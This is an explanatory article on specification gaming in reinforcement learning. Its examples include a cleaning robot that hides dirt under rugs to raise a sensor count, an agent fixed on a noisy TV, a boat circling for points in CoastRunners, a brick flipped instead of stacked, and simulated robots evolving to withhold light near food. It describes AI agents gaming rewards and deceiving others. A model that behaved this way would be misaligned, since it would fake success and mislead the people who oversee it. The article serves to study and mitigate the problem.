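# Unexpected cues in reinforcement learning: what trained agents treat as relevant in games and simulators

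## Rewards, cues and specification gaming

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. A designer supplies an environment (often a game or a physics simulator), a set of permitted actions and a rule that assigns a numerical reward after each action, but does not show the agent the right moves. Researchers have applied the method to many problems, including backgammon, Go and robot control. It has also produced many odd results, in which a trained agent scored well by doing something its designer had not intended, or based its actions on a feature of the scene that the designer had not considered.

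### One small game

How specification gaming works is easiest to see in a very small game, such as the one in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026). A simulated cleaning robot stands on a five-by-five grid. Four squares hold dirt and one holds a disposal bin. At each step the robot can move in one of four directions, vacuum, or lay a rug over dirt on its square. Vacuuming picks up one unit of dirt at a time, and on the bin square it empties the robot's load. Each round of play, or episode, lasts 40 steps.

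What the agent receives at each step is its *observation*: in this game, 126 numbers that encode the contents of every square, the robot's position and whether it is carrying anything. Its choice among the six options is the *action*. The *reward* is the number that comes back. Osei's reward depends on a cheap sensor, which counts the squares that do not read as dirty, and the agent earns a point each time the count rises by one. (Osei adds a small bonus for approaching dirt or the bin, in a mathematical form that speeds up learning without changing which behaviour is best.) The *return* is the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step:

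$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

Osei sets $\gamma$ at 0.95, so a point on the sixth step adds about 0.77 to the return and a point on the twelfth step about 0.57.

The *policy* is the rule that turns an observation into an action. Here a neural network estimates the return from each of the six actions, and the policy picks the action with the highest estimate. *Training* corrects those estimates. The robot moves at random at first, and the share of random moves falls to 5 per cent over the first 300 episodes. Meanwhile, the algorithm repeatedly revisits stored steps and shifts each estimate towards the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next situation. An action's estimate can therefore rise even when its reward comes several steps later.

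Laying a rug over dirt raises the sensor count by one, just as picking the dirt up with the vacuum does, because nothing in this loop measures whether the floor is clean. Carrying the dirt to the bin adds nothing to the count. Since the robot can hold only one unit of dirt, it has to visit the bin before it can vacuum again, but it can lay a rug and go straight to the next patch. Later rewards are discounted, so the delay makes vacuuming worth less than laying rugs.

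After 500 episodes the trained agent reached a sensor count of 23 out of a possible 24, and it had delivered no dirt at all. It had used the rug twice. (The published figures for this run are off by one. The count starts at 20, so 23 implies a gain of three squares, and Osei's accounting lists two. A patch that the robot picked up and never delivered would explain the third.)

### What the designer wants, what the reward pays for, what the policy uses

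The designer of this game wants dirt in the bin, but the program rewards a high sensor count. A programmed reward that stands in for what the designer cares about is a *proxy reward*. To check how far this reward differs from the designer's goal, Osei wrote two policies by hand before training anything and ran both on 20 random layouts. The policy that hides dirt averaged a count of 24.0 and delivered nothing, while the one that puts dirt in the bin averaged 23.9 and delivered 3.6 of the four units. The two policies would look equally good at cleaning to someone who saw only the sensor count.

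Most environments give no exact measure of this gap, but Osei's does. Every point gained on the sensor during an episode corresponds to a unit of dirt that the robot delivered, hid, or was still carrying when time ran out, which gives

$$\text{sensor gain} = \text{deliveries} + (\text{units hidden} + \text{units still carried}).$$

Osei then trained another agent with a penalty on the part in brackets. It finished with the same proxy score of 23 but behaved quite differently, with two deliveries and no rugs. That agent also had 300 more episodes and a stock of honest demonstrations to learn from, so the penalty may not explain all of the difference.

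Neither the sensor count nor the number of deliveries settles which features of the observation the policy relies on. Osei kept the dirt, the bin and the starting square in the same places in every episode. The observation contains the dirt, and it also contains the robot's position. A policy that lays a rug wherever there is dirt and a policy that lays a rug on one particular square, dirt or no dirt, could therefore look exactly alike throughout training. Someone would have to move the dirt to tell them apart. (Osei makes no claim that the agent's behaviour would carry over to a new layout.)

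A *cue* is any feature of the input that can guide an agent's actions. "Machine salience" could describe the cues that matter to a machine, but it is not an established technical term and can mean two different things. *Built-in salience* is relevance that a designer writes into the agent, such as a bonus for every change in the light. *Cue reliance* is relevance that the agent picks up in training, so that altering the cue changes what the agent does. An agent may well have built-in salience for a cue without relying on that cue. For example, an agent given a bonus for changes in the light could learn to steer by the position of the light switch, which the designer had not singled out.

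### Specification gaming

What Osei's first agent did is usually called *specification gaming*. The term is usually defined as in *Specification gaming*, by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) at the AI company DeepMind, as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". They compare it to a student who earns marks by copying the homework answers but doesn't learn the material. Behaviour must meet both parts of the definition, so a robot that wanders about and scores nothing has not gamed anything, since it fails the literal objective as well.

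Krakovna and colleagues use "specification" broadly, to include the reward, any auxiliary rewards and the choice of training environment. A simulated walker that slides along by exploiting a fault in the simulator's physics therefore counts as specification gaming. Its designer had assumed, probably without stating it, that the simulated ground would behave like real ground, and that assumption was part of the task.

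Goal misgeneralisation is a different failure, in which the reward is correct but the agent still learns the wrong cue. If Osei's robot is rewarded only for deliveries and the dirt is moved after training, the robot may keep visiting the old squares. This is not specification gaming, because the robot fails the literal objective as well as the intended one.

Many writers also call specification gaming "reward hacking". *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) notes that some keep that phrase for what happens during training, while others apply it to any exploitation of an evaluation, including after training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises a formal definition from 2022 by Joar Skalse and colleagues, in which a reward function is hackable when optimising it can lower the true reward. Osei's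 hand-written policies fit this definition, but only narrowly. Switching from the honest policy to the one that hides dirt raises the average count by a tenth of a point and reduces deliveries from 3.6 to zero. The textbook recommends logging some measure of the real task separately from the training reward, because the reward curve will look fine even when the agent is failing at the task.

### The catalogues

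Most of what people know about specification gaming comes from lists of cases. Victoria Krakovna, who led the writing of DeepMind's account of the subject, published the best-known list in April 2018. She merged collections by Gwern Branwen, Catherine Olsson, Alex Irpan and others into one spreadsheet, with a public form for submitting more cases. She included only cases that were clearly hacks, not solutions that were merely poor or surprising.

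The list opened with 30 examples and had around 60 by April 2020. A later copy, titled *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62, the newest from 2021. It includes a call for more examples, so the live list may now be longer. It also links to a separate list for goal misgeneralisation, which its compilers treat as a different kind of failure.

The entries range from the boat that circles for points instead of finishing its race to a program that pauses Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. Many involve evolutionary algorithms rather than reinforcement learning. These algorithms copy and vary a population of candidate programs and keep those that score best on a "fitness function", a rough counterpart of the reward. Some cases are documented in peer-reviewed papers, but one rests on a tweet about a home vacuum cleaner and another on a comment in an online forum. The rule for including entries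 also leaves room for judgement. In one entry, an agent in the game *Montezuma's Revenge* makes a key reappear by exploiting a flaw in the emulator, though according to a note beside the entry, this may be an intended feature of the game. In another, a simulated runner hops and dives to increase its reward. Whether that is a hack or just an ugly way of running depends on how much the designers cared about style.

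Fourteen of the 62 entries come from one earlier collection, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018). To compile it, the editors sent a call for anecdotes to the mailing lists of researchers who work on evolution in computers. They received 90 submissions and published 32, as first-hand accounts with the original experimenters as co-authors. The individual stories are therefore fairly trustworthy, but they are not a representative sample, and the editors themselves call the result a "greatest hits" collection. Not all 32 are failures, because the collection covers solutions that exceeded the experimenters' expectations and solutions that resemble those found in nature, as well as badly chosen fitness functions and bugs that evolution exposed.

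Lists like these can establish that a failure occurs, and they illustrate well the forms it takes. Krakovna defends her list by arguing that a reader shown one example tends to reply that the designer should close that loophole, and that this reply is harder to defend after fifty examples. Her argument seems right as far as it goes. Although each loophole looks obvious in hindsight, fifty different ones suggest that designers do not reliably foresee them.

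The lists give almost no information about how often specification gaming happens, because they leave out the runs in which an agent learned what was intended. This omission will lead readers to overestimate the problem, but there is also a bias in the other direction. Lehman and colleagues say that most such surprises are never published, because researchers treat them as a nuisance, fix the bug, rerun the experiment and tell the story at conferences. It is hard to know which bias is larger. Lehman and colleagues still write that their anecdotes show how "common and widespread" such results are, and Krakovna and colleagues call the behaviours common. These claims may well be true, but the collections are not enough to establish them. Osei similarly complains that the evidence consists largely of cases found after the fact.

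Measuring how often gaming occurs requires a study that fixes the tasks and the definition of gaming beforehand, then counts every run. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues did this for language models in eight settings, after noting a lack of public, systematic evaluations. For game-playing agents and simulated robots, *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) reports an attempt to measure prevalence across 15 environments, including five Atari games and four simulated-body tasks. The rates from such studies apply only to the tasks chosen. The experimenters put an opportunity to cheat in all eight language-model settings, and three of the 15 environments exist specifically to provoke reward hacking, so a percentage from either study would be a poor guide to how often gaming occurs in ordinary projects.

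### Ingenuity or failure

Whether an entry in the catalogue is a problem depends partly on the experimenter's aim. Krakovna and colleagues describe two ways of looking at the same behaviour. When a researcher uses Atari games to test whether a new learning algorithm can solve hard problems, the score is what matters. Specification gaming is then a good sign, because an agent that scores through a loophole shows that the algorithm is good at finding what it was told to find. But if somebody wants one Lego block stacked on another, an agent that collects its reward by flipping a block over has shown the same ingenuity without stacking the blocks.

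The authors place the fault in the specification, not the learning algorithm. They argue that a weak algorithm may stay closer to what the designer meant because it may never find the intricate solution that exploits a small error in the reward, while a stronger algorithm finds it with the same reward. If that is right, an error that did no harm for years can start to matter when someone switches to a better algorithm, and specifying the task correctly becomes more important as algorithms improve.

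A surprising solution isn't necessarily a hack. In the second game between DeepMind's AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's move 37 surprised human experts and proved pivotal. Krakovna and colleagues put that move and the flipped block at opposite ends of a spectrum of unexpected solutions, but concede that they have no objective way to tell the two kinds apart. The designers wanted AlphaGo to win, and the rules of Go define winning, so the move was a good one. In the block-stacking task, the reward was based on the height of the red block's bottom face, so we can call the flip a failure only if we know that the designers wanted the block stacked.

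## Why an agent switches off the lights

*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Barto and Chentanez, 2004) describes a simulated agent that kept flicking a light switch in a playroom. The researchers had decided in advance to reward changes in the light. An observer who didn't know this might suspect a bug or a badly written reward.

They wanted an agent that would pick up reusable skills before anyone gave it a task, much as children do when they play. Designers normally write a new reward for every problem, and Singh and colleagues argued that this should be largely unnecessary. They therefore used an *intrinsic reward*, which the agent's own program generates, for instance for surprise or novelty, and not for completing a task. (Reward for the task itself is *extrinsic*.)

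### The playroom

The playroom holds a light switch, a ball, a bell, a toy monkey and two movable blocks that work as buttons. Pressing the blue block turns music on, and pressing the red one turns it off. The agent has an eye, a hand and a marker, and it senses which objects are under each. It can move the eye one step at a time or send it to the hand, the marker or a random object. It can also move the hand or the marker to the eye. When the eye and the hand are on the same object, the agent can also use the actions for that object, such as flicking the switch or kicking the ball. A kicked ball travels in a straight line to the marker, and if it hits the bell, the bell rings.

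Some of these objects depend on one another. In the dark both blocks look grey, so the agent cannot tell which one starts the music. The monkey cries out only if the bell rings while the room is dark and the music is playing.

Singh and colleagues hard-wired the agent to treat only changes in light and sound intensity as salient in this room, and no other event earns intrinsic reward. For example, a pushed block jumps to a random neighbouring square, but the agent gets no intrinsic reward for the jump itself, however hard it is to predict.

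The first time a salient event happens, the program starts to build a routine for making it happen again, along with a model that predicts the routine's outcome. The reward for the event depends on how well the model predicted it:

$$r = \tau\,[1 - P(\text{event})]$$

Here $P$ is the probability that the model gave to the event just before it happened, and $\tau$ is a constant that sets the size of the reward. Suppose $\tau$ is 1. When the light first comes on, the model has nothing to go on, so $P$ is 0 and the agent earns 1. Once the model predicts the event with a probability of 0.5, the same flick earns 0.5, and at 0.9 it earns only 0.1. Singh and colleagues describe the agent as getting "bored", in quotation marks, and the word refers to nothing more than this decline. (The model also discounts its predictions slightly, so the reward levels off just above zero.)

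The agent keeps flicking the switch for a while after the reward falls, because it acts on its estimates of future return, and these take time to come down. *Intrinsically Motivated Learning of Hierarchical Collections of Skills*, a companion paper by Barto, Singh and Chentanez, says that the number of repetitions depends on the learning rate and on the agent's current estimates. The length of a bout of flicking is therefore a poor measure of how much the light matters to the agent, since a different learning rate would change it.

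### From flicking the switch to frightening the monkey

The agent began by acting at random. Turning the light on and turning it off were the easiest salient events to bring about, so they happened early, and the agent repeated them many times before moving on to harder ones. If the light came on in a new situation, the agent's prediction was poor again and the reward briefly returned.

The hardest event was the monkey's cry, which takes 14 steps. The agent moves its eye to the light switch, moves its hand there and turns on the light. It then finds the blue block with its eye, moves its hand to the block and presses it to start the music. It moves its eye and then its hand back to the switch and turns off the light. With the room dark and the music playing, it finds the bell, places the marker on it, finds the ball, moves its hand to the ball and kicks it.

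The agent kept using the light switch long after the light had stopped earning much reward, because the colours of the blocks are visible only in the light and the monkey cries out only in the dark. Someone who saw the agent flick the switch once could not tell whether it was early practice or part of an attempt to make the monkey cry out. Singh and colleagues had to inspect the agent's policies for the harder events to confirm that it had built them from the simpler skills.

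Singh and colleagues also tested whether the early practice helped with a task. Two agents received extrinsic reward whenever the monkey cried out, and one of them also received intrinsic reward. The researchers counted the steps between cries and averaged the results over 100 repetitions. The agent with both rewards learned the task much more easily than the agent with extrinsic reward alone. This makes sense because an agent that acts at random will rarely complete 14 steps in the right order, and until it does, it has no extrinsic reward to learn from.

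The comparison probably makes the method look better than it is, though. The rule about light and sound was meant to be independent of any task, but the cry depends on a light, some music and a bell, and the agent had earned reward for practising with all of them. If the task had been to line up the two blocks, practice with the light switch might have helped much less. Barto and colleagues call the experiment "merely a starting point" and say that surprise at salient events can't account for everything that makes exploration interesting.

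In the playroom, the designers chose which events the agent would treat as salient. An observer may be surprised to see the agent turn a light on and off, apparently for no reason, and then stop. Singh and colleagues wanted the agent to practise salient events until it could produce and predict them, and it did, so this is not specification gaming, as it would be if a robot darkened a room to hide a mess from a camera.

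### Robots that go dark near food

Robots can also come to switch off their lights when nobody has made light salient or rewarded darkness. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, placed ten simulated robots in a 3-by-3-metre arena. A food source and a poison source stood near opposite corners. Both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the coloured paper underneath. It gained a point for each unit of time near the food and lost a point for each unit near the poison. Each robot could also emit blue light, which the others could detect with their cameras.

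This was artificial evolution, not reinforcement learning. A robot's behaviour depended on 33 "genes", which set the strengths of the connections in a small neural network and didn't change while the robot was in the arena. After each generation, the program kept the best-scoring 200 of 1,000 robots, then mixed and mutated their genes to produce the next 1,000. Mitri and colleagues ran this for 500 generations and repeated the whole process 20 times. (The news report by Yong (2009), in *Robots evolve to deceive one another*, reads as if physical robots had competed in a laboratory, but they evolved in a computer simulation that closely modelled real ones.)

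In one version of the experiment, the robots emitted blue light at random, half of the time. As they became better at finding food and staying near it, more of the blue light came from that part of the arena. The light became a cue to the food, although no robot was signalling. After nine generations, the robots were significantly attracted to the light.

The attraction was a problem for a robot that had already found food, because only eight of the ten could feed at once and they sometimes pushed each other away. Mitri and colleagues therefore ran another version in which the genes also controlled the light. They measured how much information the blue light gave about the direction of the food, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The measure rose to about 0.12 by generation 16 and then fell sharply. From generation 52 onwards, robots were much less likely to emit light near the food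 than near the poison.

The robots never hid the food completely. In the last ten generations, 61.5 per cent of them emitted no light near it, but 11.2 per cent lit up there more than half of the time. Mitri and colleagues attribute this to negative feedback. As fewer robots lit up near the food, blue light became a poorer guide to it, and the robots' attraction to the light declined. A robot that still lit up then drew fewer rivals and lost fewer points. Eventually, selection against the light was too weak to remove all the mutations that brought it back.

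The evidence for this explanation is reasonable but not overwhelming. If it is right, selection against the light should be stronger when robots are more attracted to it. Mitri and colleagues found a significant correlation of this kind in 11 of the 20 runs, and the average correlation was small, at 0.13. They also cut the rates of mutation and gene mixing a hundredfold halfway through the experiment. The robots then emitted light near the food a third less often, so mutation does seem to have maintained some of the emission. But the light revealed as much about the food's location as before, because the robots foraged better and more of them crowded around the food.

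Yong's headline calls this deception. The word fairly describes the effect, since a dark robot leaves its rivals without useful information, but we can infer little from it about what happens inside the robot. Discussing related experiments by Floreano's group, the review *After 150 years of watching* notes that functionally deceptive behaviour can emerge in very simple systems. The controller here has only 11 inputs and 3 outputs.

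A playroom agent that turns off a lamp and a robot that stops shining near food behave similarly for different reasons. The playroom's designers rewarded changes in light, and later the task required darkness. The robots' score did not include light, but robots that emitted less of it near the food tended to score higher because of how their rivals responded to it. Removing light from the playroom agent's list of salient events should therefore end its early flicking of the switch. The robots have no such list, but making them unable to detect blue light should end the selection for darkness.

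### The noisy TV

The playroom agent could earn intrinsic reward only from a short list of events. A designer who doesn't want to write such a list can reward the agent for anything that it fails to predict. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents in this way in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games, generally without giving them any reward from the game. A neural network $f$ predicts what will follow from the current observation $x_t$ and the action $a_t$, and the agent earns the squared error of the prediction:

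$$r_t = \lVert f(x_t, a_t) - \phi(x_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

The function $\phi$ turns the next observation into a set of features, so the network does not have to predict every pixel. With one choice of features, the agents scored higher than random play in 75 per cent of the Atari games, although their reward never included game points. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers lead players towards new things, so seeking novelty often raises the score.

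This bonus has a well-known weakness. Some prediction errors occur because the agent hasn't seen enough, and they shrink as it learns (researchers call this *epistemic* uncertainty). Others occur because the world itself is random, and no amount of learning removes them (*aleatoric* uncertainty). The bonus pays for both. If the reward is the surprise of an outcome, $-\log p$, then even an agent with a perfect model earns on average the entropy of what happens next:

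$$\mathbb{E}[r] = -\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)$$

If a television switches to one of eight equally likely channels whenever the agent presses a button, each press earns the agent $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits, however long it has been watching. The agent earns nothing in a corridor it knows well, and it earns something in an unexplored room only until it has learned what the room looks like. It therefore collects the most reward by staying in front of the television. This is known as the *noisy TV problem*. The playroom reward has the same weakness in principle. If the lamp had come on in one of ten colours at random, and the agent's sensors had registered the colour, the agent could never have predicted it with a probability much above 0.1, and each flick would have kept earning about 0.9.

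Burda and colleagues did not see the problem in their games, so they built a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms to produce it. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal. Agents rewarded only for reaching the goal never found it, while agents that also received the prediction bonus typically learned to reach it every time. Burda and colleagues then added a television to the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. The television "drastically" slowed learning, but in some long runs the agents still learned to reach the goal consistently. Those agents were also rewarded for reaching the goal, so the result doesn't show whether an agent with only the prediction bonus would ever leave the television.

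Watching the television counts as specification gaming because the agent maximises the bonus without doing the exploration the bonus was meant to encourage. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024), a mathematical analysis of intrinsic rewards, calls TV-watching a "reward-hacking policy". The playroom agent also earned its reward by pressing a switch, but it learned from the presses, and its reward fell as it learned.

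### Remedies

The problem was known before it was named. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), by Augustine Mavor-Parker and colleagues, traces the problem and its earliest remedy to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991. Schmidhuber proposed rewarding the agent for *learning progress*, meaning a fall in prediction error over time. Random channels produce large errors, but those errors don't fall, so in theory the agent gets no reward from them.

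Another remedy is to have the agent predict only the features of a scene that help infer which action it took. Static on a distant screen doesn't depend on the agent's actions, so these features should exclude it. But if the agent holds the remote control, its actions do affect the static, and the remedy fails. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) still describes finding features that are robust to randomness as an open problem.

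Another method is to count how often the agent has visited each situation and reward it for reaching rare ones. This kept agents away from noisy TVs in small grid worlds, but counting is impractical when almost every image is new. Mavor-Parker and colleagues instead estimate how much noise to expect and subtract it from the prediction error. Other researchers train several models and reward the agent when their predictions differ. After enough training on a random television, the models should all predict the same average picture, so the reward disappears even though the prediction is always wrong.

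Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, returned to learning progress. In their version, one network predicts the next observation and another predicts how large the error would have been before the latest round of training. The reward is the difference:

$$r = \text{expected old error} - \text{new error}$$

They compared this with six other methods in Mountain Car, a standard simulated driving task. In the noisy variant, an extra action froze the car and replaced the agent's observation with random numbers. The table gives the share of 100 regions of the task that each method visited, averaged over five runs.

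| What the bonus pays for | Without noise | With noise | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress (Hou and colleagues) | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| Distance from situations already met in the episode | 82.2% | 53.5% | 34.9% |
| Error in predicting the output of a fixed random network | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Prediction error minus expected noise | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
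| Distance between successive situations | 89.2% | 32.5% | 63.6% |
| Prediction error on features tied to the agent's actions | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

Features tied to the agent's actions did worst under noise, as expected when an action causes the noise. Learning progress lost the least, but four other methods explored more when there was no noise. Its lead over disagreement in the noisy variant is also small compared with the variation between runs, so five runs are not enough to say which is better. Noise can have a much larger effect than it did in this task. Hou and colleagues changed the Atari game Space Invaders so that idle actions replaced the screen with a random photograph. The method that had scored highest on the normal game lost its entire score, while their own method lost 3.9 per cent.

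The results depend heavily on how the method measures progress. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tested several bonuses in an environment that was half predictable and half random. Raw prediction error failed completely. Schmidhuber's learning progress did better, but on average it finished slightly worse than random exploration, because it judged progress from single samples and sometimes rewarded the agent for chance changes in the noise. A newer version, which uses a neural network to generalise across situations, brought the average error below 3.0 after 13,400 steps, compared with 34,400 for Schmidhuber's. *Curiosity-Critic* cautions that the older method isn't always worse than acting at random. Hou and colleagues similarly concluded mathematically that a comparison with one sampled earlier model can give a negative reward even when the agent has learned something, and that averaging over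 the earlier errors prevents this.

Bonuses based on disagreement among models have also worked well despite random distractions. In *CIG*, Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026) compared seven bonuses on twelve tasks, some of which had a random distraction that depended on the agent's actions. Their own bonus starts from disagreement and subtracts whatever earlier steps in the same planned sequence would already have revealed, so the agent earns little for gathering the same information twice. In the noisy grid-world tasks, this bonus and an older one based on disagreement kept producing successes throughout training, while the methods without several models fell to almost none. Without noise, the ranking was less clear, and in one maze a method that rewards varied observations had about twice as many successes as theirs.

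These experiments can't show whether a bonus fails because the agent learned badly or because the bonus favours the wrong behaviour even when the agent learns perfectly. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) separates the two by working out which policy earns the most, without training an agent. Its example is a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At startup the agent makes a permanent choice. It can inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but turns the display off for good. Or it can keep the display on and press buttons that change the digits and colours by a rule the agent already knows. It can observe the alarm either way.

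The agent learns more by inspecting, because no finite period of silence can prove that the alarm will never ring. It also loses no information when the display goes off, since it knows the rule and could simulate the output. But it earns a larger bonus for surprise by keeping the display on. The first reading gives two bits of surprise on average with either option. After that, each reading of the running display gives another bit, because its colour is random, while the switched-off display gives none. Viteri and colleagues prove that every policy that maximises this bonus skips the inspection, however lightly the agent discounts future reward. A bonus for rarely seen observations leads to the same choice when the agent adds it up over 64 steps or more. So does a bonus for *empowerment*, which measures how much the agent's actions can influence what it observes.

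The proof concerns the best policies in an invented world, so it does not predict how a particular agent will fare in training. It does mean that better training alone would not solve the problem for these bonuses. Viteri and colleagues also prove that a bonus for total information gained, added up without discounting, always favours the more informative policy if the number of possible worlds is finite and the agent starts by giving each of them some probability. Keeping track of those probabilities is difficult, however, and Hou and colleagues say that methods for estimating information gain require a lot of computation and are hard to scale to visual settings such as Atari games.

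## Rewards that pay for the wrong event

Agents also learn unintended behavior when they are rewarded for a task rather than for curiosity. The best-known example comes from a boat-racing video game.

### The boat in the lagoon

Most people understand the aim of CoastRunners as finishing a boat race quickly and preferably ahead of the other boats. But players score by hitting targets along the route and get no points for progress around the course. OpenAI included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games, assuming that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an OpenAI blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes what an agent learned when rewarded with that score.

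The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets again and again, arriving each time just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored 20 per cent more on average than human players, and Clark and Amodei write that completing the course in the normal way could not have scored as much. (They give no raw scores, and they don't say how many runs or players the average covers.)

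Some invented numbers show why circling can beat finishing. Suppose that the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99 and that finishing the race pays 100 points after 50 steps. At the start, that prize is worth

$$100 \times 0.99^{50} \approx 60.5.$$

Suppose also that a loop in the lagoon takes 4 steps and pays 5 points, and that the boat can go on looping for ever. The loops are worth

$$5\,(\gamma^4 + \gamma^8 + \gamma^{12} + \dots) = \frac{5\gamma^4}{1-\gamma^4} \approx 122.$$

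Looping for a while and then finishing earns the boat less than looping forever. One more loop delays the finish by 4 steps, which lowers the value of the prize by 2.4, from 60.5 to 58.1, but the loop's reward is worth 4.8. The same is true before every loop. The break-even reward is about 2.5 points per loop, so a designer who wanted the boat to finish would have to halve the value of the targets or double the prize.

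Changing the discount factor doesn't help with these numbers. At 0.95 the loops are worth 22 and the finish 7.7, and at 0.999 the loops are worth 1,247 and the finish 95. A time limit does help, because it takes 72 steps for the loops to be worth more than the prize. If the race stopped after 60 steps, the best plan would be to loop twice and then head for the finish.

As with Osei's robot, the score doesn't show which cues the agent relied on. Clark and Amodei report no test in which anyone moved the targets.

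Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, mention similar loops in three Atari games, where an agent kept repeating a poor route for a small recurring reward, and in a three-by-three gridworld version of the boat race. Clark and Amodei suggested that the boat could have learned from human feedback on its play or by imitating human players, who nearly all try to finish.

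### The upside-down brick

OpenAI took its reward from an existing game, but Popov, Heess and colleagues at DeepMind wrote their own for *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017). They wanted a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another within 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. When they rewarded only stacked bricks, the agent learned nothing, because random movements hardly ever stack one brick on another.

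They therefore turned to *reward shaping*, extra reward for intermediate progress. In the version they published, the agent gets 0.125 at each step when its fingers are around the brick, 0.25 when the brick is at least 3 centimetres above the table, and 1 when the bricks are stacked. It also gets additional rewards that rise smoothly as its fingers approach the brick and as the brick approaches its place. They used the brick's height as a proxy for a successful grasp, since the brick can only be that high if the arm is holding it.

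In an earlier attempt, the program calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick. This led to the flip that Krakovna and colleagues describe, because turning the brick upside down raises its bottom face. Popov and colleagues mention the incident in only part of a sentence and report no score for it. Their final agents stacked the bricks in 95.5 per cent of 1,000 trials.

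The same sentence mentions an agent that grasped the brick but never stacked it, because the grasping reward would stop before the stacking reward began. This resembles the boat's failure to finish the race, but it may have had a different cause. The boat had found a way to score more points than it would by racing. With the published values for the brick task, an agent that held the brick in the best position for the whole episode would earn at most 75 points, while agents that stacked reliably earned more than 100. If the earlier values were similar, stacking would have earned more points and the agent had not discovered it.

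Popov and colleagues also trained agents without shaping. They started episodes at points along the path of a controller that could already do the task, so the agent often began close to success. The plain reward for stacked bricks was then enough, and every training run produced a reliable policy within a million steps. However, the method needs a trained controller or a human demonstrator.

### Bonuses that cancel out

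Popov and colleagues warn that shaping typically changes which behaviour is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, had worked out a form of bonus that does not. The designer gives every situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which might measure how close the agent is to the goal. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives, on top of its ordinary reward,

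$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

A step towards the goal earns a bonus, and a step back costs roughly as much. (Osei's small bonus for approaching dirt or the bin had this form.)

To see why the best policy stays the same, add up the bonuses along a path. The first step gives $\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)$. The second, after discounting, gives $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)$, and the two terms with $\Phi(s_1)$ cancel. Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping, because everything folds away except the two ends:

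$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F_t = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the path never ends and the potential is bounded, the $\gamma^T$ term shrinks to zero. If the episode ends at a goal, the designer sets the potential there to zero. In both cases the total bonus is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started. The bonus therefore shifts every policy's return by the same amount and cannot change their ranking.

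Suppose the boat starts at a place with a potential of 10 and returns to it every 4 steps. The bonuses on the first lap add up to $(0.99^4 - 1) \times 10$, or about −0.39, and over endless laps they add up to −10. They also add up to −10 if the boat goes straight to the finish, so circling earns it no extra bonus.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that single steps around a cycle can earn positive bonuses, so it is too strong to say, as people sometimes do, that a cycle generates no shaping reward. The total for a lap can also differ from zero. With a potential of −10, the first lap would earn about 0.39, and the endless laps and the direct route would both total +10.

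Ng and colleagues also proved that any other bonus, except a simple rescaling of the reward, may make the best policy worse at the original task unless the designer knows more about the environment. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003) later showed that an agent with potential-based bonuses makes the same updates as one that starts training with the potential added to its estimates of return. The potential therefore works like a first guess at how good each situation is.

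### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the best policy under the original reward, even when that reward is wrong. In CoastRunners the original reward is points for hitting targets, so adding even a well-chosen potential would leave circling as the best policy. The theorem could help a designer who starts with a reward for finishing and wants to add intermediate rewards. These could include a bonus for progress along the course, provided the boat lost it again by turning back. Points for targets that keep reappearing would not qualify, because the boat can return to the same place with more points each time.

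A time limit can also weaken the guarantee. If the episode stops after $H$ steps, the term $\gamma^H\Phi(s_H)$ remains, and *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) explains that this term depends on where the policy has taken the agent by then. The guarantee may not apply at all when a language model writes the bonuses. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that such rewards need not have the potential-based form, and that a bonus given at every step can favour delaying the end of a task.

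The theorem also doesn't cover how quickly an agent learns. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that a bad potential can make learning arbitrarily slow. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026), using small maps where an agent must find the only gap in a line of wall or lava. The agent sees only a few squares around it, reaching the goal earns less than 1 point, and stepping into lava ends the episode with no reward.

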